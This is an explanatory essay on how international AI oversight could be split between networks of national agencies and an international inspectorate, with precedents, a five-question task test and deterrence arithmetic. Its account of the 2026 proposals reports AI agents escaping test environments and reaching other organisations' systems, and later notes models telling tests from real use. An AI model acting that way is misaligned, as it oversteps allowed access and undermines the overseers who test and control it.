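# Dividing international AI oversight between a network of national agencies and an international inspectorate

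## Network bodies, inspectorates and the current proposals

In international oversight of AI, governments jointly study, test or check the most advanced AI systems and agree on rules for them. Little of this oversight is binding so far. National agencies do most of the work. These are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, that test, regulate or study AI in one jurisdiction. Proposals for an international layer mainly call for either a network body or an inspectorate. In a network body, the national agencies keep doing the work, with at most a small secretariat to coordinate them. An inspectorate is a permanent international staff that answers to no single state and has a legal right to enter sites and examine records.

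Three facts help show whether a body is a network or an inspectorate: who employs the people doing the work, who grants them access, and who signs the finding.

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 group of large economies set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, is a network body. It has a small secretariat in Paris. A country's reviewers are mostly officials on loan from other governments, such as bank supervisors and prosecutors. The country under review supplies the documents and arranges the interviews. The reviewers draft a report, which the member governments then meet to debate and adopt. The review is a state audit, meaning a check of the country's own oversight system. The reviewers assess whether the country's supervisors do their job, but do not go through any bank's books themselves.

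The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has overseen civilian nuclear programmes since 1957, is the standard example of an inspectorate. It employs its own inspectors, who may not take instructions from their home governments. A state that has signed a safeguards agreement must let them in to check its nuclear material. The agency's staff reach their own conclusion, and its Director General reports to a board of 35 governments.

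The contrast is not absolute, because IAEA inspectors enter only countries that have agreed to inspections, and governments on the board still decide what to do about a bad finding. The main difference is when a state consents. An IAEA member with a safeguards agreement has consented in advance, on terms it cannot change when inspectors arrive. A country under financial review has to agree to cooperate each time, though the threat of a public blacklist gives it good reason to.

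### Six functions and two slippery terms

The jobs that governments and researchers want done internationally fall into six functions:

- Scientific assessment: experts gather the evidence on what AI systems can do and how they fail, and publish a common account of it.
- Standard-setting: governments and engineers agree how developers should test and secure their models and what records they should keep.
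- Evaluation sharing: agencies that have tested a model pass their methods and results to agencies elsewhere.
- Incident reporting: companies and governments tell one another when an AI system has caused serious harm or come close to it.
- Compute accounting: someone keeps a checkable record of advanced AI chips, where they are and how much computing they do.
- On-site verification: people go into laboratories and data centres to find out whether a declaration is true.

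Each function breaks down into tasks, such as collecting information, checking it, judging it and publishing the result, and different bodies can take different tasks. A national agency could collect incident reports from companies in its country, while another body judges whether two reports from different countries describe the same fault.

"Compute", short for computing power, can mean either the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model or capacity, the number of operations a set of chips can do per second. The total is like distance and capacity is like speed. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second but achieving 40% of that in practice, would need about 29 days to do 10^26 operations. A count of chips therefore gives an upper limit on what someone could have trained, but doesn't show which models they trained or how much compute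 they used.

A "frontier model" is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so the set changes every few months. Legislators have set thresholds using training compute, which does not measure what a model can do. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk. The threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI is 10^26.

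### The Finland–Norway call

The most prominent current government proposal came out of several AI containment failures in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had got into non-public files on a government health statistics portal, although a later review found that it had seen no sensitive personal data. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes both cases and a third from Anthropic. All three happened in testing, before the systems reached customers.

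On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly. The statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), is about a page long and contains three demands.

The signatories want companies to have transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.

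Governments and regional organisations are to develop and coordinate common standards and become more transparent, including by sharing reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific capacity, expertise and evaluations they trust.

The last demand is that UN members build on existing mechanisms and explore a new international institution. This institution would set standards, "enable verification" and convene governments when models pass certain capability thresholds.

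The wording is softer than the title. "Explore" creates no commitment, and "enable verification" could describe either an inspectorate or an office that merely recognises certificates from national agencies. Oddly, the word "mandatory" appears in the demand addressed to companies, although only a government can make a test mandatory. The demand addressed to governments does not mention legislation. The signatories also did not define a frontier model. Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) that they did not specify the thresholds, create an agency or bind anyone. All of this would be left to later negotiation.

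The signatories at launch were 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the Finnish-language press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) from the President of the Republic of Finland. Two of the 22 were from Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Eight of the 20 countries were EU members, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The countries outside Europe included Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Nine more countries joined soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*.

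Which countries are absent matters more than how many have joined. The day after the launch, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as missing. Most of the companies that build frontier models are based in the United States and China, and at the end of October The Independent Singapore still reported both as absent. Britain seems to be pursuing a rival plan rather than refusing to cooperate, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency.

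Støre and Stubb continued their effort by hosting an online meeting on 28 October with leaders from 31 countries. Experts from the interested states were then to discuss possible international mechanisms, according to the Cotidianul article *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. After the meeting, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that willing countries begin with a pilot scheme for sharing incident reports.

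### What kind of institution?

The supporters do not agree on this, and some of them have models in mind that belong to different families.

Støre compared the new institution to the IAEA, A News reported in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also prefers the IAEA model and would like the body to sit inside the UN, but he is open to other options so that nobody rejects the idea merely because it falls under the UN. The Romanian outlet DCNews, relaying an interview with Politico, read that as a reference to the White House. In the same account, Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency would take up the subject, because those groups are more focused than the UN.

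Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister and another signatory, had cited a different precedent at the G7 summit in June. AI executives and leaders there discussed a forum in which democratic countries would work out standards for advanced models. According to an OpenAI official quoted in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, Carney likened the forum to the Financial Stability Board. He chaired the board from 2011 to 2018. The G20 created it after the financial crisis, and it is a network of finance ministries, central banks and regulators with no inspectors of its own.

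Singapore went furthest in separating technical standards from verification. Five days after the launch, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. He cited the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, as a precedent for technical standards and the IAEA as a precedent for verification. Biometric Update describes these as separate jobs that need different institutions. Balakrishnan suggested a modest start, with comparable testing methods and incident reports shared across borders.

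In November a smaller group of six governments (Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a "Paris call for AI safety and security", which needs no institution. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce these commitments. The American and Chinese governments did not join, nor did Google and Meta.

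### The case for a network

Konstantinos Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, agrees with much of the Finland–Norway call. He considers the testing, common standards and incident reports essential but has doubts about the new institution.

He thinks too few organisations outside the companies can understand and test a frontier model. A handful of firms hold most of the chips, money, expertise and access, so a government that wants to regulate them has to ask them for the evidence. A new international body alone would not change that. He wants more capacity in the emerging network of AI safety and evaluation institutes, and enough coordination between them that a test in London is comparable with one in Nairobi.

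His precedent is the internet, which no single organisation runs. One body develops technical standards, regional registries hand out number resources, another body coordinates identifiers such as domain names, and each has a narrow job. He relies particularly on the example of security. In 1988 the Morris worm, an early piece of self-spreading software, disrupted large parts of the internet, and the response was confused. This led to a coordination centre, which never became a world cybersecurity authority. Other response teams formed in different countries and industries, and in 1990 some of them founded FIRST, a forum through which they still exchange information.

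Komaitis writes that a network for AI would need common standards for evaluation, security, data handling and reporting, and trusted ways to pass on sensitive information. Institutes would need accreditation to show that they can handle frontier systems safely, and a route to controlled access to the models. He also points to the value of local knowledge, which tends to be missing from arguments for a central body. A researcher in Nairobi, for example, may spot a failure in a local language or a public service that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss.

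He mainly thinks that supporters of an inspectorate overlook how little authority achieves without expertise. A new inspectorate would have to recruit from the same small pool of people as everyone else, and if it succeeded, governments would depend on one centre instead of a few companies. This argument seems right, though incomplete, and it is relevant to any plan with a large international staff.

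Supporters of an institution worry instead about distrust between states, which Balakrishnan, as Biometric Update reports, says now compete over advanced technology. The internet is a weak precedent here because its participants mostly benefit from complying. A network operator who ignores the common standards is cut off from everybody else, and a security team that shares a vulnerability usually gets help fixing it. A state that conceals a training run from its rivals loses nothing and may gain a lead. Comparable tests and good accreditation do not help much if a state doubts that its rival has disclosed the model at all. Komaitis concedes that AI is a very different technology with a far more concentrated architecture, and concludes that independent expertise must spread. One could equally conclude that a few big sites are easier to inspect than millions of small ones.

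AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, considers the whole discussion a detour. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, objected that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports his view that the EU and the American government could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, with prison terms or fines in the billions. This is a serious objection to waiting for a treaty, but it is less of an answer for a country such as Kenya or Singapore, whose courts have little power over a laboratory in California.

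### The American position

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. At the same meeting, Xi Jinping called for the United States and China to coordinate on preventing AI security risks and to keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also reports that, according to China's foreign ministry, Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", though the ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism.

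Trump's objection, then, is to global rules, and he has left some room for dealing with China directly. His objection still damages an inspectorate more than it damages a network. International inspectors can enter sites only in states that have agreed to let them in, and an agreement without the United States would leave out many of the sites that matter most. A network can begin with whichever agencies are willing, and companies can volunteer access even where their government will not sign, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in Paris. But a network cannot oblige companies to keep that access open.

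The UN General Assembly will take up the matter at an informal plenary on 15 December 2026. By then the Finland–Norway call will have circulated for almost three months as a single proposal, though it contains at least half a dozen. Engineers can agree on a test method if they are patient. To tell each other about near misses, governments need a secure channel and a reason to use it. Verifying that a rival's data centre is doing what its owner declared may require outside inspectors with a right of entry. The institution's designers have to decide, for each task, whether other governments will accept a national agency's word.

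## How to test whether a task needs international staff

Suppose developers must test a model before they release it. A national agency could collect their test records for years without anyone abroad objecting. But other governments may object to the agency checking those records, especially if one of the developers is among the country's biggest exporters.

The designer considers collecting, checking, judging and publishing separately, and asks five questions about each. The national agency keeps a task unless the answers give a reason to move it, because the agency already has staff and legal powers in its own country, and a new international body would have to acquire both.

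| Question about the task | Answer that favours national agencies | Answer that favours international staff |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reporting state, or one of its firms, gain from a false or missing report? | No | Yes |
| Can outsiders check the result without access? | Yes | No |
| Does one country's failure undo everyone's effort, or is one good effort enough? | One good effort is enough | One failure undoes the rest, and the country that fails profits from it |
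| Would the work expose secrets to a rival? | Yes, whatever limits the parties agree | No, or agreed limits would protect them |
| How fast must the answer come? | Faster than an outside team could travel | Too fast to negotiate entry each time |

The questions about motive and outside checking matter most, because a task needs international inspectors only if someone would gain from a false report and outsiders could not expose it themselves. If either condition is missing, inspectors add very little. The answers on weak countries, secrets and speed then help settle how many states the inspectors must cover, on what terms they enter, and whether they need a standing right of entry.

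### Pooling work and taking it out of the parties' hands

*Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal, 1998) distinguishes two reasons, often confused, for setting up an international organisation: centralisation and independence. Centralisation means that one standing office handles work that governments would otherwise have to arrange among themselves. Thirty countries form 435 pairs, so an office that keeps a single reporting format and contact list saves a lot of correspondence. Independence means that the people doing the work can act without any one government's permission. Other governments may then believe a finding they would not accept from the state concerned.

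A task can need a central office without needing independence from the members, or the reverse. A shared library of test methods needs an office, but anyone who doubts a method can try it, so the office does not have to be independent. A small secretariat inside a network body can do that work. Checking whether a rival has hidden something requires independence above all. A state audit needs more independence than the library but less than checking a rival.

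Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, argue that states choose informal bodies over formal organisations when they want more flexibility, speed or ambiguity, or weaker enforcement. A government may therefore propose a light network because it thinks the design is better, or because it prefers an arrangement that nobody can enforce against it.

Institutions also do not transfer well from one problem to another. *Trust but Verify* (Abbott, 1993) studied the provisions on information in arms control and other treaties, starting from the idea that states tend to design agreements around their strategic situation. *Information and International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2010) compared such provisions across nearly 200 treaties and notes that missing information about performance is often a major barrier to cooperation. The IAEA's ability to count uranium is therefore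 weak evidence that AI needs something similar. The strength of the comparison depends on whether the states involved have the same reasons and means to hide things.

### Who gains from a false report?

Much of the argument about networks turns on this question, although the two sides do not always put it that way.

Slaughter's *A New World Order* (2004) makes the best-known case for government networks, in which regulators, judges and other officials deal directly with their counterparts abroad. She distinguishes information networks, enforcement networks and harmonisation networks, which bring national rules closer together. Officials in a network can only persuade one another, but each has power at home, so a regulator who is convinced can go back and issue an order. Slaughter writes that even a supranational body with formal authority over its national counterpart cannot enforce that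 authority and has to rely on information and persuasion. She thinks pooling information and setting standards together, which she calls "the Weight Watchers model of global governance", can be enough for some problems.

Slaughter's examples come largely from American regulators. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began approaching foreign agencies in the early 1980s. It signed memoranda of understanding with them, trained hundreds of their staff and, when a partner lacked the necessary powers, generally asked it to seek new legislation. The SEC wanted foreign markets to have rules like its own, because a strong regulator abroad extended the SEC's reach. Many of the countries whose staff it trained were building a system from scratch and had asked for help. Slaughter says that she can only generalise from clusters of examples and that others will have to test the claims network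 by network.

Pierre-Hugues Verdier studied the Basel Committee of banking supervisors, the securities regulators' organisation IOSCO and the International Competition Network for antitrust authorities, and summarised the results for a legal blog in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009). These networks did well where the countries' interests converged. Regulators in developed markets coordinated their work against securities fraud, and antitrust authorities reduced delays and inconsistencies in reviewing international mergers.

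Networks of national regulators struggled when somebody stood to lose. The Basel Committee's capital standards raised bank capital worldwide in the early 1990s, but banks then gradually obtained looser treatment from their national regulators, and the committee could do almost nothing about it. Verdier argues that this happens because national regulators answer to people at home. They usually cannot offer a concession on another subject to close a deal, so they weaken the standard or accept the one that powerful states prefer. Afterwards they come under pressure to treat their own firms leniently, and the network cannot monitor them.

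A defender of networks replied on the same blog, in *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), with a list of achievements that included accounting standards, the mutual recognition of drug regulation, and bank capital. The two sides judge bank capital differently, and both have a point, since capital did rise before the standard began to slip. On balance, Verdier's account is more useful for sorting tasks because it gives a condition under which networks fail. Slaughter's securities example also fits that account, since the SEC and its trainees both wanted the training to work.

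For AI, the designer should ask separately about the motives of the company, the agency and the government above it. An agency may want the truth while its ministry is trying to protect a national champion. The company might also want its rivals abroad to face stricter checks, and so could be willing to share information about them.

States face a prisoner's dilemma when each gains by cheating, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if all complied. The economist Scott Barrett (1999) points out that when states play such a game only once, a decentralised arrangement defeats the common good. Governments deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them more reason to comply, but only if they can find out who cheated last time.

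### One failure or one good effort

Economists can state the question about weak countries precisely. In the standard theory of public goods, the amount available to everyone is the sum of all contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount equals the smallest contribution, as with a sea wall that each landowner builds along his own stretch. Under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest contribution.

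Suppose three countries contribute 2, 5 and 9 units of effort. The sum is 16, the weakest link is 2 and the best shot is 9. If the middle country increases its effort from 5 to 8, the sum rises to 19 and the other two results do not change.

Hirshleifer found that underprovision is considerably milder under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary sum rule, and worse under the best-shot rule. A country that neglects its stretch of a flood wall floods itself as well, whereas with a best-shot good everyone is tempted to wait for somebody else to pay. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this prediction in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, using participants who contributed in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed it.

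Even if AI safety is only as strong as its weakest link, the weakest country often needs help rather than inspection. If it wants to test models properly but lacks the engineers, it needs training and money. International staff with a right of entry would only confirm a shortage it already knows about. The case for inspection arises when the country profits from weak oversight, for example by attracting developers who want to avoid a strict regulator. Hirshleifer's reassuring result does not cover that country, because it gains more from weak oversight than it loses from the resulting harm.

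Barrett (2007) classifies global public goods and separates weakest links from mutual restraint, in which states agree on what they ought not to do. He also notes that states can supply a "single best effort" good alone or in a small group. An effective method for detecting a dangerous capability might be one, since other agencies can use it once one agency has developed and shared it. The risk is that each agency leaves the others to fund the work, and the remedy is an agreement on who pays.

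### Access, secrets and speed

Outsiders can check some of a national agency's results remotely. If an agency reports that a model sold to the public refuses a certain kind of request, a researcher in another country can quickly test this. A false report would soon embarrass the agency, so other governments can rely on such reports without trusting the agency much. Outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only internally, and last summer's containment failures all happened before the systems reached customers. In intermediate cases, outsiders can establish that something exists but cannot tell what it is for. The designer should then assign international staff only the checks that require entry to the site.

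The need to protect secrets can count against using international staff. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, observe that states may worry about inspections exposing their secrets to adversaries. The worry grows with the number of other uses a technology has. An inspector who enters a shipyard to count one class of warship can hardly avoid seeing what else is in the dock, and AI has far more uses than a shipyard. Managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets, can ease the problem. Ho and colleagues add that automated monitoring, possibly with AI, might allow closer inspection of large training runs without revealing much sensitive information.

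Some tasks will remain where the state has a motive to mislead, outsiders cannot see the answer, and no limits on access would satisfy the state's security services. These tasks stay with the national agency by default. Its reports will not convince other governments, so an honest designer records these tasks as gaps instead of counting them as covered.

Whether speed favours a network depends on whether it means the time needed to negotiate an arrangement or the time needed to get an answer once the arrangement exists. Slaughter lists speed among the general virtues of networks, and Ho and colleagues warn that international standard-setting tends to be slow while frontier AI changes quickly. They suggest working with faster expert bodies and letting smaller groups of states deal with urgent risks first. Once an arrangement exists, a national agency can telephone a company in its own country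 within the hour, but its counterpart abroad has to ask, and the answer may depend on relations between the two governments at the time. Inspectors whom a state has already agreed to admit do not need to ask again, so a treaty that took years to negotiate might still lead to a faster visit.

### How much detection is enough?

Even if a state has a motive to cheat and outsiders cannot see whether it does, international staff are worth having only if they make cheating sufficiently more likely to be detected. Simple arithmetic can help judge this.

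Let G be what a state gains from a breach that nobody detects, L what it loses when others catch it, and p the probability that they do. If detection also wipes out the gain, the expected return on the breach is

(1 − p)G − pL.

This becomes negative, and the breach stops paying, when

p > G/(G + L).

If G = 10 and L = 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 0.2. These values of G and L are illustrative and in arbitrary units, and nobody has measured either quantity for AI.

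| Chance of detection | Expected return on a breach (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | +7.5 |
| 0.25 | −2.5 |
| 0.30 | −5.0 |

The case for an international inspectorate depends on how much it adds to what other governments can already find out, and on whether the existing chance of detection is already enough to deter a breach. If national agencies and intelligence services together would catch 5% of breaches, inspectors who raise that to 30% change the behavior of a state that weighs the risk of being caught. If existing arrangements would already catch 25%, that state would comply anyway, and the same inspectors add only slightly to the deterrent.

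Several weak checks may do as well as a strong one. Five checks, each with a 5% chance of catching the breach, together catch it about 23% of the time, which is just above the threshold. But this calculation assumes that the checks are independent, which is why Abbott and Snidal's point about independence matters here. Five checks by offices that report to the same minister may be little more effective than one if the minister would rather not know about a breach.

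The threshold also depends on when the state is caught. The formula assumes that a state loses its gain if it is caught, but a state that has already finished training the model and copied it keeps that gain. Its expected return becomes G − pL, and the probability of detection that inspectors need to deter it rises to G/L, which is 0.25 in the example.

Chayes (2006) says governments want reassurance from verification as well as deterrence, and argues that who verifies has become one of the main differences since the Cold War. Reassurance requires a much higher chance of detection than deterrence does. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is cheating, and inspectors with a 0.30 chance of catching a cheat find nothing. By Bayes' rule, its suspicion should fall only to about 15%. With a 0.90 chance of detection, it would fall to about 2%. An inspectorate could therefore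 be good enough to deter the rival and still leave its neighbours nervous, unless they also believe the rival has weighed the risk of being caught and been deterred.

### From four institutions to single tasks

Ho and colleagues compiled the most useful existing list of jobs for an international AI body, with eight functions grouped into four model institutions. The group included researchers then at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which develop frontier models, and academics such as Duncan Snidal, who also wrote about formal organisations in 1998 and informal ones in 2011.

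| Model institution | Functions | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Politicisation; thin science |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards; support their implementation; monitor compliance; control inputs such as chips | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO); Financial Action Task Force; IAEA | Persuading states to join; fast-changing risks; limiting the scope |
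| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop frontier AI; distribute access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Technology with dangerous uses; lack of infrastructure and education |
| AI Safety Project | Conduct or support safety research | The physics laboratory CERN; the fusion project ITER | Access to models; drawing researchers away from companies |

They also marked which functions each of four objectives would require. Monitoring compliance is marked "no" for harmonising regulation, "maybe" for ensuring safe development, and "yes" only for managing geopolitical risk. This fits the question about motive, because countries have much more reason to cheat when they are competing for an advantage than when they merely want compatible rules.

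Sorting by task matters most for the governance organisation, because its precedents differ in kind. Ho and colleagues describe a range of monitoring. At the mild end, states report on themselves, as under the Paris Agreement on climate. In the middle, bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force and ICAO monitor whether countries have adopted good rules and sometimes whether they enforce them. At the far end, there could be detection and inspection of large data centres, partly modelled on the IAEA. The paper's definition of "monitor compliance" covers audits, evaluations, certificates and licences, which need not all be handled by the same people. For example, a national agency can issue a certificate based on someone else's check, and a company can hand over records to an agency that will never judge them.

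Splitting the tasks also reduces what governments have to agree on at once. Ho and colleagues expect consensus to be harder to reach as monitoring becomes more intrusive. If one organisation is to both write the standards and inspect the data centres, a dispute over inspection could delay the standards, even though publishing a standard reveals no secrets and anyone can read the result. Singapore's foreign minister avoided this problem by proposing different precedents for the two jobs. Sorting by task can also cover incident reporting, which is not among the eight functions.

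Dividing tasks between bodies has drawbacks. Ho and colleagues grouped functions together because they saw synergies between them, though they left open whether a different grouping would work better. They were probably right about some of the synergies. People who check compliance discover which rules are badly written, and they can tell a colleague in the same organization more easily than a separate agency in another country. Handovers can also go wrong, because one body may collect records in a form that the next cannot verify, or remove the detail on which the judgment depends. So where the answers don't clearly favor separating two tasks, it makes sense to keep them together.

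### Where the test fails

Deterrence depends on someone being willing to punish. With G still at 10, lowering L from 40 to 1 raises the threshold from 0.2 to about 0.91, and hardly any inspectorate could promise a chance of detection that high. If the penalty stays at 40 but governments impose it only one time in ten, the expected loss on being caught is 4 and the threshold is about 0.71, so a state facing a 0.30 chance of detection could still expect to gain by cheating.

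Inspectors cannot fix this, because they supply p and other governments supply L. The two need not come from the same institution. Verdier describes how powerful countries coerced offshore financial centres into cooperating more, through network bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force. For AI, Ho and colleagues suggest making access to advanced systems or computing power depend on taking part, or restricting AI imports from countries without certification, much as states refuse flights from places without ICAO certification. Such measures would hurt a small country badly, but it is much less clear who would impose them on the United States or China. The main penalty for either of these two may be that the other stops holding back. That could be a large loss or none at all, depending on how much each thinks it is giving up by complying.

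The test can also fail earlier, because governments answer the questions differently. *The politics of verification*, a study of arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union, treats "adequate" verification and "trust" as essentially political and subjective ideas that groups with different interests will interpret very differently. Better sensors do not settle such a dispute. One government may accept a 0.30 chance of detection while another rejects anything under 0.90, and both may have calculated correctly from their own values of G and L.

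The answers are also self-serving. A state that means to cheat will say that it has nothing to gain from a false report, and will claim that unusually many of its buildings contain military secrets. The designer should therefore ask each government about the others. If France trusts the British agency's account of a British laboratory, France can accept leaving the task to that agency. Each task then depends on the answer of the most suspicious government whose participation the arrangement needs. This makes the test stricter, and it lets a single obstinate state push a task towards inspectors or out of the agreement. The designer then has to decide whether the arrangement can do without that state.

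Governments may agree on whether a task needs international staff and still not build the body that answer calls for. In *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, Roger (2016) doubts that governments choose informal bodies mainly because they suit the problem. Using a dataset of formal and informal organisations, he argues that the reason is often that officials in powerful states want to keep their autonomy, or that politicians want to get round opponents at home. A ministry that would lose a task under the five questions will probably dispute them.

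## Scientific assessment and safety standards

Scientific assessment and standard-setting mostly consist of reading, arguing and drafting, which don't require a right of entry. Two groups of scientists already publish international assessments of AI, and governments have run a common system of aviation standards since the 1940s. The work is harder when a finding depends on data that a company hasn't shared, or when other governments doubt a government's claim that it applies a standard.

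### Two assessments, partly by the same people

The *International AI Safety Report* originated at the summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government commissioned it and chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as its chair. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second edition in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Shorter updates appear between editions, such as the *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), which covers technical safeguards and risk management.

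More than 30 people write the report. Outside specialists read the early drafts, and a consolidated draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the panel's members, and the countries listed include China but not the United States. Panel members give technical feedback but do not approve the text, and the chair has ultimate responsibility for the report. The secretariat has 14 people, nine at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, Bengio's institute in Quebec.

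The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government, so the panel includes two Americans despite the US vote, as well as two scientists from China. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

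The panel first met in March and published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Governments appoint the members but do not approve the text. The members report broad consensus, though none has to endorse every point. A UN office coordinates the secretariat, but the drafting staff answer to the panel on content. UN News (2026) describes the panel's job as "scientific rather than regulatory", and its reports feed into a yearly discussion among governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The founding resolution limits the panel to non-military AI.

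The UN panel covers many subjects, including jobs, education, languages and human rights. The second edition of the Safety Report is narrower than the first and concentrates on risks from the most capable systems. Both identify problems with the evidence. The Safety Report found that reliable testing before release has become harder because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. The UN panel adds that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly receive the data developers choose to share.

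A conclusion shared by the UN panel and the Safety Report is weaker evidence than two independent findings. Besides Bengio, UN panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf also worked on the Safety Report, as senior advisers. The panel also cites the Safety Report as its source for the point about data.

### What the assessors can check

Reviewing published research does well on all five questions. Some governments would like a more optimistic or pessimistic summary, but anyone can check it against the papers. The work exposes no secrets. One good review serves every country, so a weak research base in one of them does not spoil it. Someone still has to pay for it. Britain has done much of the work for one assessment, while Germany, Japan, Spain and a private foundation supported the other.

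Unpublished results are harder to verify. If a company tells the assessors that its unreleased model gave novices no useful help with a biological weapon, the company gains from being believed, and nobody outside can rerun the test. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that the interim Safety Report drew only on published sources and had no way to take in proprietary or classified data. Even a table of scores from a cooperative company may not settle the matter, because some methods for detecting deception work on a model's internal activity, which outside evaluators can study only if the company gives them deeper access.

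When a company has a motive to mislead assessors and outsiders cannot verify its claims, somebody has to check inside the laboratory. A national agency with legal powers over the company can do this for the assessors. International staff are needed only if other governments distrust the agency and intend to act on the result.

In the meantime, the assessors could state publicly which results others have reproduced, which a national agency has confirmed, and which only the company has reported. This would take little effort and would let readers discount the unconfirmed results.

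The pace of AI progress also favours a light arrangement. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the length grows roughly three- to eightfold between annual reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which 195 governments approve a summary line by line, takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment. A body that worked like the IPCC would be describing systems that nobody used any more. Even at the slower doubling rate, task length would grow about 380-fold over five years if the trend lasted that long.

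### Does the secretariat need to be independent?

The first argument for an independent secretariat is that a report's wording can come under political pressure. Pouget and her co-authors note that critics accuse the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise. Ireland's representative on the Safety Report's advisory panel published a dissent from the interim version, complaining that its tone was too negative. Such open pressure is fairly harmless, but a host government can apply pressure more quietly because it employs the staff and can decline to renew the funding. Britain also wants people to use AI, and its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote in the foreword to the second edition that the effort would build trust and enable adoption.

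Companies also have influence. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers of the 2026 edition. The writers decide which comments to accept, but they can hardly dispute a reviewer's claim about a model when they have no way to check it.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) observes that an international organisation seems to be more credible and effective when it has a permanent secretariat independent of its members. This is based on research by co-author Ranjit Lall into how international institutions perform.

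More independence would solve only part of the problem, because the people writing both assessments already have full discretion over the content. It may also lead governments to take less notice. Pouget and her co-authors wanted the UN to produce a slow, broad report with its member states, because officials who have argued over a text are more likely to use it. They wanted a separate group of scientists to write a fast annual report on advanced AI. They warned that a purely scientist-led process inside the UN might dilute the discussion of risk without gaining the political weight that member states' involvement brings. The General Assembly then set up a process quite close to this. The dilution has not been severe so far, since the preliminary report discusses deception and loss of control at some length, but it is unclear whether governments will act on it.

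An independent office without legal powers would not get more data out of the companies either, which is Komaitis's objection to a new international body. There is a better case for a small permanent office funded by many governments for several years at a time. Such funding would remove most of the host's leverage, and the office would not need a right of access to company data. The UN panel would also benefit from this kind of funding, since its secretariat acknowledges that it could not have done its work without this year's donors.

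### Writing a standard, setting a threshold, checking a state

Standard-setting covers three tasks. Engineers write procedures for work such as testing a model or protecting the files that contain it. Governments decide which models the rules apply to. Somebody then has to check whether each state enforces the rules it has accepted.

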